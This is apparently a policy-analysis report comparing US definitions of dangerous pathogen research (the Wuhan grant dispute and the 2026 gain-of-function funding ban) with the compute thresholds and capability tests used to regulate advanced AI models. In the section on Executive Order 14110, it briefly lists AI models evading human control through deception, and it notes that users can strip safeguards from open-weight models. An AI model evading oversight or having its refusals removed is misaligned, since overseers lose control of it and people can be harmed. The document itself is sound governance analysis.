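In a letter to Congress on 20 October 2021, NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, wrote that NIH had reviewed the research plan before funding it and found that it did not fit the definition of ePPP research "because these bat coronaviruses had not been shown to infect humans". Becerra (2022), writing as HHS secretary, also reasoned that the experiments "were not reasonably anticipated to increase transmissibility or virulence in humans". He added that a virus's ability to bind to a human receptor in a laboratory study or an animal is not the same as an ability to infect people.

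NIH's argument rests on the 2017 definition's focus on danger to humans. Nobody had shown that the starting viruses infected humans, and NIH did not expect combining parts of them to make them more transmissible or virulent in people. It therefore did not anticipate that the result would be a potential pandemic pathogen, and it had nothing to refer for review.

Tabak's reason is the weaker of the two. It concerns the starting viruses, but the framework applied to research expected to *create* a dangerous pathogen, whatever it started from. "Had not been shown" also describes the available evidence, and there may be little evidence about a newly discovered virus because few people have studied it. NIAID's procedure may have encouraged this focus on the starting viruses. According to the inspector general, NIAID's screening began with proposals that "involve research with a PPP", which a reader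 could easily take to mean a virus already known to be one.

Becerra's reason addresses the outcome, so the critics have to show that NIH should have foreseen a more dangerous virus. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, pointed to EcoHealth's application to renew the grant. He told The Intercept that its entire rationale was that SARS-related viruses of this kind posed a pandemic risk, and he could not see how EcoHealth could also argue that officials should not regulate them as potential pandemic pathogens. In Senate testimony, Ebright (2024) argued that the Wuhan researchers had built viruses with an enhanced ability to infect human cells and that the work was enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research.

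Bloom's point is a good one but doesn't quite prove the case. A family of viruses can pose a pandemic risk even if each member is unlikely to cause a pandemic, and the 2017 definition requires that the particular pathogen be "likely" to spread and cause severe disease. The Congressional Research Service describes a study under the grant in which researchers gave one bat virus the spike proteins of eight others. If, for illustration, each hybrid had an independent 5% chance of being a pandemic pathogen, a reviewer assessing them one at a time would clear all eight, yet the chance that at least one was a pandemic pathogen would be about 34%. The framework covered "research", which suggests assessing the whole project, but it set no probability threshold, so even a reviewer who arrived at 34% could have cleared the project.

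The sick mice don't prove that NIAID's forecast was unreasonable either. Tabak called the result unexpected, and a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong. NIAID had thought enhanced growth possible enough to write a rule about it, which is consistent with thinking it unlikely. But a reviewer told to err on the side of inclusion should probably have referred such a project, at least to the internal committee.

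### Two meanings of "gain-of-function" in the Senate

At a Senate hearing in May 2021, Anthony Fauci, then the head of NIAID, told Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, that NIH "has not ever and does not now fund gain-of-function research" at the Wuhan institute. When the two argued again that July, Paul suggested that making an animal virus more transmissible to humans was gain-of-function research. Fauci replied that qualified NIH staff had judged that the work in question was not.

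Paul was using "gain of function" in roughly its ordinary scientific sense, and in that sense he had a strong case, since a hybrid virus that makes mice sicker than its parent does has gained a function. Fauci was using the narrower definition in federal policy. His answer was defensible under that definition, though it depended on the same contested forecast as NIH's classification. Neither sense was obviously the right one for a public hearing, and Fauci flatly denied the claim without indicating that he was relying on a technical definition.

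NIH later chose its words more carefully. Becerra's letter relayed NIH's assurance that it had never approved a grant for coronavirus research that would have increased transmissibility or lethality "for humans". Those last two words bring the claim close to the 2017 definition. Others mixed the terms. The inspector general's auditors said in a footnote that they would use "gain-of-function" and "ePPP" interchangeably. When Daszak thanked NIAID for its approval in 2016, he wrote that he was happy that "our Gain of Function spending pause has been lifted", though NIAID had just decided that the pause did not apply.

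The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic found in 2024 that EcoHealth had used taxpayers' money for gain-of-function research in Wuhan, contrary to Fauci's statements. At a House hearing that May, one member accused Daszak of hiding behind technical definitions and said that research can be gain-of-function without meeting them. The member also noted that HHS had only ever reviewed three proposals, out of the thousands it received each year. That figure is more relevant to oversight than the argument over the term, because the P3CO framework would not have required a review even if everyone had agreed to call the Wuhan work gain-of-function research.

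### One experiment under four definitions

The experiment, as NIH described it, can be checked against each definition since 2014. Officials would have had to classify it before it began, knowing the plan but not that the mice would become sicker.

Whether the 2014 pause applied depends on the meaning of "SARS viruses". If the term means only the virus behind the 2002 outbreak, it excludes the SARS-like bat viruses, which is presumably what Lambert meant by "technically". Ebright reads the term as covering the hybrids and called Lambert's conclusion a "deliberate misrepresentation". The broader reading has some support, since the government had said that "influenza" in the same sentence meant any influenza virus, and NIAID, in its first letter, treated the hybrids as possibly covered.

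On that broader reading, the rest of the 2014 definition is not hard to meet, since greater pathogenicity in any mammal was enough. The Congressional Research Service records the defence that the modified virus was no more transmissible because the original could already infect human cells, but this does not address pathogenicity. It is still unclear whether anyone should have "reasonably anticipated" sicker mice, so the experiment could fall inside or outside the pause on Ebright's reading. On NIH's reading, it falls outside.

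The 2017 definition has no list of viruses, so the argument about what counts as SARS does not arise. The deciding word is "humans", because an experiment in mice gives only indirect evidence of how a virus would behave in people. NIH's judgment is easiest to defend under this definition. Even a reviewer who knew the result could have concluded that a virus that made mice sicker was still not likely to be highly transmissible between people. It is unclear how probable an outcome must be to count as "likely" or "reasonably anticipated".

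The 2024 definition would have ruled out Tabak's reason for not reviewing the project, but not Becerra's. It applies "regardless of its progenitor agent", so officials could no longer clear a project merely because its starting viruses had not infected anyone. It also covers viruses that cause moderate disease. But the new virus must still be "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" in humans, and because of the word "likely", the experiment would probably still have fallen outside Category 2. It might have fallen under Category 1, which covers listed agents. U.S. Right to Know reports that a 2023 rule change added some SARS-like hybrids to the select agent list, but it is uncertain whether the hybrids in this experiment would qualify.

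The word "potential" is important for the July 2026 policy, which followed the executive order of May 2025. That order also broadened the federal definition of gain-of-function research. According to U.S. Right to Know, NIH then told grant recipients to identify research on any agent with "the potential to cause disease" that met the new definition. A virus can have that potential before anyone has shown that it infects people, so NIH's 2021 reason would be a weak argument under such wording.

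Under that wording, the experiment would probably have come under scrutiny, but it is unclear how strictly officials would have treated it. If the scientist and the institution had classed it as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, it would have gone to the federal review body for the benefit-risk assessment it never received. If they had classed it as dangerous gain-of-function research outright, no agency could have funded it. The 2025 order also banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", including China, so the classification alone could have ended the project at a Wuhan laboratory.

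## What does the 2026 US funding ban count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research?

In July 2026 the US government barred its agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The category covers seven kinds of experimental result in almost any harmful microbe or toxin. Most of the definition comes from a May 2025 executive order. NIH stopped dozens of grants under that order before the full policy existed.

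### The 2025 order and the suspended grants

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025. It gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy and called for a suspension of federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The order defined this as research on an infectious agent or toxin that could have "significant societal consequences" and that would "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes. The outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy on dual use research of concern. That policy covered only 15 named agents and required a risk management plan for projects that met its definition. The order instead suspended funding, at least temporarily, for projects that met its definition, whatever the agent.

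Two days later, in its *Implementation Update* of 7 May 2025, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research. In another, of 18 June 2025, it announced that it would terminate projects run by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend all other projects that met the definition. The order let agency heads make exceptions if they reported them to OSTP, but NIH refused to accept requests for exceptions. It also gave grant holders twelve days to search their own projects for work that NIH had overlooked.

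By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research. Those figures come from Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C and wanted the grants restored. In a letter to the White House, NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Tuberculosis featured so heavily partly because one of the seven outcomes is "conferring" resistance to a useful treatment. NIH flagged twelve of the tuberculosis awards for that reason. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies looked for the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, persist through treatment or evade the immune system. Earlier rules mostly did not cover such work. The tuberculosis bacterium was not among the 15 agents covered in 2012, and the 2017 definition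 did not mention drug resistance.

NIH could have read the order more narrowly. The order's definition opens with research on an agent that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The grammar is muddled, but on one natural reading a project must make the agent more harmful or more contagious before the seven outcomes matter. A drug-resistant strain is harder to treat but not necessarily more harmful or contagious, so on that reading creating one would not always count.

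Officials inside NIH seem to have disagreed about some projects too. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that Memoli overrode NIH reviewers and suspended nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they had judged safe. If so, about half of the tuberculosis suspensions depended on which official applied the definition.

The group also argued that the studies posed little risk compared with tuberculosis itself, which kills about 1.3 million people a year, and that some of the studies aimed to weaken the bacterium. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led a letter that July objecting that the suspended work already received a high level of scrutiny. This objection is weaker, because the order was based on the view that existing scrutiny was inadequate.

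The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 with no new policy. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that critics of gain-of-function research who had welcomed the order now feared the administration would not impose meaningful restrictions. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed draft policies as an NIH contractor, called the delay "very disappointing". The government released the policy on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late.

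### Seven outcomes in almost any organism

Under the U.S. government's policy, research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets both an *outcome test* and a *consequences test*. It meets the outcome test if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of these results:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules);
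2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other protective measures in medicine or farming, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. altering its host range or its tropism, meaning the tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
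7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

The list sets no minimum size for any of these changes, so even a slight gain in stability counts. "Altering" the host range seems to include narrowing it. The ban still does not cover the bacterium that makes insulin, because making insulin is not on the list.

Officials widened the 2025 wording in several places. They added "substantial risk", which brings in work that does not aim at any of the outcomes. They dropped the opening phrase about pathogenicity and transmissibility, which removes the argument that a strain that is only drug-resistant falls outside the definition. They also extended the item on susceptibility to cover animals and plants as well as people. The 2012 policy exempted work that disrupted immunity for a clinical or agricultural reason, but neither the order nor the new policy has that exemption.

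The policy defines "biological agent" very broadly. It takes the definition from a federal criminal statute on biological weapons and adds toxins. The definition covers any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of one, that can harm a human, animal, plant "or other living organism", or that can cause food, water or equipment to deteriorate. Read literally, this includes bread mould and bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria and that some doctors use against drug-resistant infections. A scientist who changed which bacteria such a virus infects would be altering its host range and would meet the outcome test. Purely computational work is outside the ban unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern".

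The policy text describes a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), an update for FASEB, a federation of biology societies, also contrasts the policy with earlier frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens. The 2012 rules did use such a list, but the 2017 definition already applied to any pathogen. Each earlier definition had one narrow part, the list of agents in 2012 and the required result in 2017. The 2026 outcome test has neither, so almost all the narrowing has to come from the consequences test.

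The policy replaces the rules for dual use research of concern and for gain-of-function research with this single definition. In 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* said it was unclear whether the two would remain separate categories.

### "Significant negative societal consequences"

Research meets the consequences test if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines such a consequence as an event that has substantially negative effects on a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge of patients that impairs the health system. Several smaller harms, for instance to farming, tourism and hunting, can together be enough. The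 harm may also come from an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that somebody could use to do damage. This test covers accidents, misuse and damage to crops and livestock, whereas the 2012 policy was mainly about misuse and the 2017 framework was limited to human pandemics.

The definition sets no probability threshold for "could", so many cases will depend on how a reviewer reads the word. The hypothetical influenza virus that could have avoided review in 2017, because it was not "highly virulent", easily meets the 2026 definition. Scientists had made it deadlier, and a virus that might kill millions could plainly have significant negative consequences. No federal agency could fund that work now.

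Drug-resistant tuberculosis is harder to classify. The policy does not tell reviewers whether to compare a modified agent with what already exists in nature, so they could defend different answers. One reviewer might picture a resistant strain escaping from a laboratory into a city and decide that it meets the test. Another might reason that one escape would change little, because resistant strains already circulate and more than 10 million people fall ill with tuberculosis each year.

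### Where the ban ends and review begins

The policy also has a category for "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after review by an independent body. The same seven outcomes apply to both categories, but they differ in likelihood, since potential research only "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes.

The policy comes close to defining the minimum likelihood that triggers it. Its glossary defines "has the potential" to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". HHS never explained "reasonably anticipated" this fully. But the policy does not define "substantial risk", which separates research that agencies may fund from research they may not.

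Suppose that "non-trivial" begins at 2% and "substantial" at 20%. A project with a 1% chance of producing a listed outcome needs no special review, one with a 10% chance goes to the review body, and one with a 30% chance cannot be funded. If another agency sets "substantial" at 5%, it would refuse to fund the 10% project instead of sending it for review. The likelihood matters only for outcomes the scientist is not seeking, because research that seeks a listed outcome meets the outcome test even if it will probably fail.

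NIH has also changed how it describes the projects it suspended in 2025. At the time, it suspended them for "meeting the definition" of dangerous gain-of-function research. Its notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describes the same projects as "identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research". The change matters a lot to the scientists involved, because the notice lets flagged projects go through the new process once the review body and the guidance exist. Some projects may still be rejected. If a tuberculosis project deliberately sought a resistant strain, the policy's wording would seem to ban it unless reviewers found that it did not meet the consequences test.

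### What is left to weigh

The policy justifies the ban on the grounds that the benefits of some research do not outweigh the risks "in any circumstance". Officials have in effect weighed the benefits and risks of a whole class of experiments in advance, so no argument about the particular benefits of a project in that class can get it funded.

For potential research, the policy requires the review body to ensure that a project "does not meet the definition of DGOF research", which is again a question of classification. The body also receives a full assessment of risks and benefits, and must base its recommendation partly on that. It could not recommend a project that falls under the ban, however great the benefit, though it could presumably advise against a project outside the ban that offers little benefit.

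Reviewers can also ask for changes. Each reviewed project needs a risk mitigation plan with experimental modifications "to ensure no DGOF research will be conducted", so a team might redesign its work until it no longer fits the definition. The policy also says the plan is not a way to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research", which is odd because its main table permits potential DGOF research after review. The drafters presumably meant that the plan must remove the danger rather than just contain it, but agencies will have to explain this to the people writing the plans.

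A footnote to the definition's consequences test states that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, and that this benefit "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences". Apparently, a reviewer could therefore count the value of an expected vaccine when deciding whether a project is dangerous gain-of-function research, whereas harms and benefits are normally weighed after a project has triggered review.

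This is much weaker than the 2017 exemption for vaccine development, which removed such work from the category altogether. The footnote does not specify how much benefit is enough, or whether it covers basic research that might lead to a drug ten years later, as many tuberculosis studies might. It also applies only to the definition of the banned category, so a vaccine project that escaped the ban because of its benefits would still seem to count as "potential" research and need review.

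Only the expedited review provision expressly requires that benefits exceed risks. It lets agency heads ask for a decision within 30 days if the work meets that condition and either responds to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security.

### Arguments about the ban

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy in The Wall Street Journal on the day of its release. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), one of his three principles was that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". There is a reasonable argument for banning research by category, since a flat ban removes a source of error in assessing single projects. Scientists and funders have reasons to be hopeful about a project's benefits, and the people who would suffer in a pandemic take no part in the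 assessment.

How well the ban works depends on how it defines the prohibited research, and microbiologists objected to that definition. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's (ASM) complaint that the policy "broadly defines" several categories of research whose loss would leave the country less able to deal with infectious disease and future outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, saw the policy as a step towards holding other countries to US standards, but within the US he would have funded safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reported similar worries among infectious disease and biosafety experts.

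The policy partly addresses this objection by stating that it does not prohibit the development of "essential medical products" or countermeasures against biological weapons. But much of the work that microbiologists want to protect happens before anyone can show that it will lead to a product.

Some of the dispute goes back to the 2025 order. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time that Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter oversight, cautiously supported the new rules, while several other experts found the wording vague and too broad. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised parts of the order but warned that it threatened crucial research. The July 2026 policy addresses some of this criticism by defining the consequences that matter and giving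 borderline projects a route to funding, but it keeps all seven of the order's outcomes and widens the one on susceptibility.

The number of projects the ban will stop depends heavily on who applies it. The post *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) describes a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues of roughly 20,000 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Only 15 reported experiments that met the federal criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. In 2025, NIH suspended or flagged more than 200 of its own awards. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the review appeared before the July policy and, as the post's full title says, most dangerous research is not called gain-of-function. Still, the gap suggests that a cautious agency would stop far more projects than a strict reader of the criteria would.

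The ban could also prove too loose. A university that wants to keep its grants has an incentive to read "substantial risk" and "could" narrowly, and the definition leaves room for that. The ban doesn't cover research without federal funding. The 2025 order called for a strategy on such research within 180 days. The 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping it nationwide would require further legislation, and leaves the options to an interagency working group.

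### Putting the policy into practice

The policy also prohibits federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or with foreign institutions or individuals of concern. This prohibition applies even to harmless experiments. The policy required officials to establish a published list of covered partners within 120 days.

Counting from the policy's date, agencies had until mid-October 2026 (90 days) to set up the review body and until mid-November (the same 120 days) to give universities guidance on applying the definitions. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused until NIH had set its own requirements, a pause that meant more than a year without funding for some of them.

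NIH has also proposed changing what triggers its safety guidelines, which for nearly 50 years have applied to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes a replacement covering all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". According to NIH's comparison table (2026), the draft would cover natural agents that cause disease in humans, most genetically modified cells and organisms, and toxins and prions, if the work carries a known or potential risk to human health. It would therefore apply to a team growing an unmodified tuberculosis strain.

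The biosafety draft governs how laboratories work safely, while the July policy governs whether the government will fund the research. Their scope also differs. Making a wheat fungus resistant to fungicides could fall under the funding ban because of the threat to agriculture, but not under the biosafety draft if the fungus poses no risk to people.

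## How did computing power come to define a dual-use foundation model?

US officials began their first special rules for advanced AI models much as they had with pathogens, by describing the harm they feared. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by the dangerous things it could help people do. But nobody knew how to apply that description to a model before it was trained. The order therefore set a temporary threshold, a fixed amount of training compute, which determined which companies had to report to the government.

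### Two definitions in one order

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) gives the main definition. A dual-use foundation model learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

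- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

A model meets this *capability definition* even if its developer has added safeguards meant to block these abilities. A chatbot that refuses every question about weapons would still count if someone could easily remove the refusals.

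The order required companies to report on models they were still planning, so applying the capability definition meant forecasting what a model would be able to do, as with "reasonably anticipated" in the pathogen rules. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to qualify, according to Henshall's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023).

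To address this problem, the order required the Secretary of Commerce to write "technical conditions" for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour.

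Commerce never replaced the 10^26 figure, so the reporting requirement depended on that compute threshold for as long as the order lasted. A company whose model could help someone build a weapon did not have to report it to the government if training had taken 9 × 10^25 operations. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* noted the mismatch between the two definitions and suggested that any model above the threshold was necessarily a dual-use foundation model too. That reading is charitable, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on weather records alone would cross the threshold without having learned from broad data, as the definition required.

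The reporting requirement was also much weaker than a review, because the order did not require anyone to carry out a benefit-risk assessment or approve a model before its release. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed the safety tests.

### Why officials counted operations

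Three months before the order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for governing the most capable models, compared several possible triggers in an appendix. A regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but would have to work out which planned models might have them, and might lengthen the list until it burdened harmless models. Or the regulator could cover only models expected to outperform those already shown to be safe. That rule would keep up with progress, but a new algorithm might make a model riskier in ways that are hard to judge from outside. The paper did not fully endorse any option, but it presented compute as the simple one.

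Developers plan a model's training compute in advance for technical and financial reasons. The Institute for Law & AI notes that no developer can train a model without compute and that regulators can verify the amount afterwards. Compute also tracks capability to some degree, because models trained with more compute and data generally make fewer errors in prediction. How well it tracks danger is disputed, but in 2023 there was no other obvious measure that a company could apply to a model before building it.

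The high price of compute also spares small developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone, so a company that reached the threshold could presumably afford to comply. The paper called for a clear exemption below the threshold, so that academic groups would know the rules didn't cover them. Because better algorithms were expected to make models below the threshold more capable over time, it also suggested a formula to lower the threshold automatically, much as US law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation. Biden's order had no such formula and relied on officials to update the threshold.

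### Where 10^26 came from

The order does not explain its choice of number. *Frontier AI Regulation* had proposed 10^26 as an example, which suggests, but does not prove, that the order's drafters took it from there.

There is better evidence of the threshold's purpose. Scharre told Henshall that, at a briefing he attended, an official said the administration had set the threshold to exclude current models but probably catch the next generation. No model had passed it at the time. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had taken about a fifth as much compute. Epoch also found that the compute used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. At that pace, it would grow fivefold in about 14 months.

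So officials set the threshold above the best model of 2023, not at a level where anyone had shown that models become dangerous. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold "arbitrary", which is fair in the sense that 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 would have served about as well. Still, a threshold just above the existing models is practical because companies have no new obligations for products already on sale, and officials have some time to prepare before the first reports on larger models.

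### Working out a model's training compute

The threshold of 10^26 operations is the total computation used to train a model. The Institute for Law & AI compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in operations per second, to the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story, mistakenly gave the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second".

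For a model that generates text, two numbers give a good estimate. One is the number of parameters, and the other is the number of *tokens*, the words and fragments of words in the training data, counting repeats:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The computer first processes the token, which takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

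For OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. This is close to the 3.14 × 10^23 that Morrison Foerster cites, which is about 1/318 of the order's threshold.

Now take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for download in July 2024:

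6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is more than three times the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26. A model of that size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the US threshold. The formula overestimates the computation for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, unless one counts only the parameters in use. It also leaves out any training after the main run.

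Outsiders often know neither number, because many companies publish neither. They can estimate from the hardware instead:

training compute ≈ chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40% utilisation for 65 days, or about 5.6 million seconds. Multiplying these gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations again. The same chips would need about six months to reach 10^26.

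The order used this arithmetic in a separate requirement to report large computing clusters, meaning groups of linked machines able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that limit would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 29 days at 40% utilisation.

Morrison Foerster equated the cluster limit with about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That figure uses Nvidia's peak speed for calculations in which the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, a shortcut called sparsity. Without sparsity, the rated speed is about half, so the limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 chips.

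### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed

On 26 January 2024, Commerce began collecting information through a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Any person or company in the US would have to notify the bureau each quarter of training runs above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send them questions, which they would have 30 days to answer. The rule could cover planned runs only because a run's compute can be predicted before it starts.

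The proposed rule repeats the order's capability definition almost word for word. But that definition affects only the questions the bureau would ask, because the duty to notify applies to "any AI model training run" above the computing-power threshold. Officials left biological models to a separate survey.

The proposed rule counts a common step in AI calculation, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, as two operations. A company that counted it as one would report roughly half the compute. The cluster limit would exclude speed gains from sparsity, which come from skipping calculations that involve zeros. The rule defines training to include both the main run and later fine-tuning, but leaves unclear whether a developer must add their compute together. This could matter to a company just below 10^26 operations.

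Nearly a year after the order, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds. It acknowledged that the compute threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It expected reporting to take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies shared the work equally.

The government relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. The bureau therefore stressed that weapons makers would need AI models that were available, reliable and secure against attack. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told Henshall that using the act to compel disclosure was already "very aggressive", and that action against the developers of unsafe models would have a weaker legal basis. Broader legal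 power might have let officials do more than collect reports.

### Open-weight models and the capability definition

The capability definition mattered more in another part of the order, which directed Commerce to study dual-use foundation models with "widely available" weights. *Weights* are a model's parameters, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency, received 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024.

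NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) repeats the capability definition and applies the term to Mixtral 8x7b, a model from the French company Mistral AI that anyone could download for free and that was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. NTIA used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, although it noted that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities. Within two months of each other, NTIA treated Mixtral as a dual-use foundation model and another part of the Commerce Department set its reporting threshold above virtually every model in use.

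NTIA assessed what it called *marginal risk*, the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. Publishing a model's weights adds little, for example, if a would-be attacker could get the same help from a closed chatbot or a textbook. Open weights let researchers with little money take part in AI development, and hospitals and banks use a model without sending private data to another company. But users can strip out safeguards by training the model further, and the developer cannot see how they use it or take it back.

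NTIA considered whether the government should restrict open weights, monitor them, or accept or promote them. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, so it advised the government to monitor the risks and not to restrict open weights "at this time". The monitoring would include measuring how long open models take to match a capability that first appears in a closed one.

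That delay could give officials a warning, but only if the dangerous capability appears in a closed model first. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after someone had developed or released a model with that capability. Unlike the reporting rule, NTIA's study included a comparison of benefits and risks, though for a whole class of models at once. Officials also weighed a whole class of research in the 2026 pathogen policy, and they chose to ban it.

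### Revocation and the AI Diffusion Rule

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce had not finalised its reporting rule by then. Another Trump order called for a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's.

The 10^26 threshold, which had triggered reporting to the government under the order, remained in an export regulation for a few months after the order ended. Commerce had published the regulation, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (usually called the AI Diffusion Rule), on 15 January 2025. It limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries and, for the first time, controlled exports of model weights. A company generally needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless an exception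 applied.

The Commerce Department exempted open-weight models, the ones foreign users could obtain most easily, however much compute their developers had used. It judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting people publish them outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since controlling those would achieve little while anyone could download something stronger. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

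## What do declarations, companies and statutes mean by "frontier AI"?

People use "frontier AI" for the most advanced models, but the documents that define the term use different tests. Company pledges and international declarations define it relative to the best existing models. US bills and statutes mostly use the 10^26 FLOP threshold from Biden's order, and since 2025 several have also used the developer's revenue as a criterion. A model can therefore count as frontier AI under one text but not another, and under a relative test it can lose that status as better models appear.

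### Comparing models with the best ones

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. It admitted only companies that built frontier models, which it defined as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Read literally, this definition excludes a new model that only equals its best rival, and nearly every model already on sale. The founders can't have meant to exclude their own products, which were the obvious examples of frontier models.

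Governments used better wording that November in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at a summit in England. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also mentions narrow systems with harmful capabilities. But "today's" is ambiguous. If it refers to November 2023, the threshold stays at about the level of GPT-4, which many models had passed by 2026, including some that anyone can download. If it refers to the day someone applies the definition, the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve.

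In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their definition removed the ambiguity, perhaps unintentionally, by dropping "today's" and referring to the most advanced models. It also leaves out narrow systems. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

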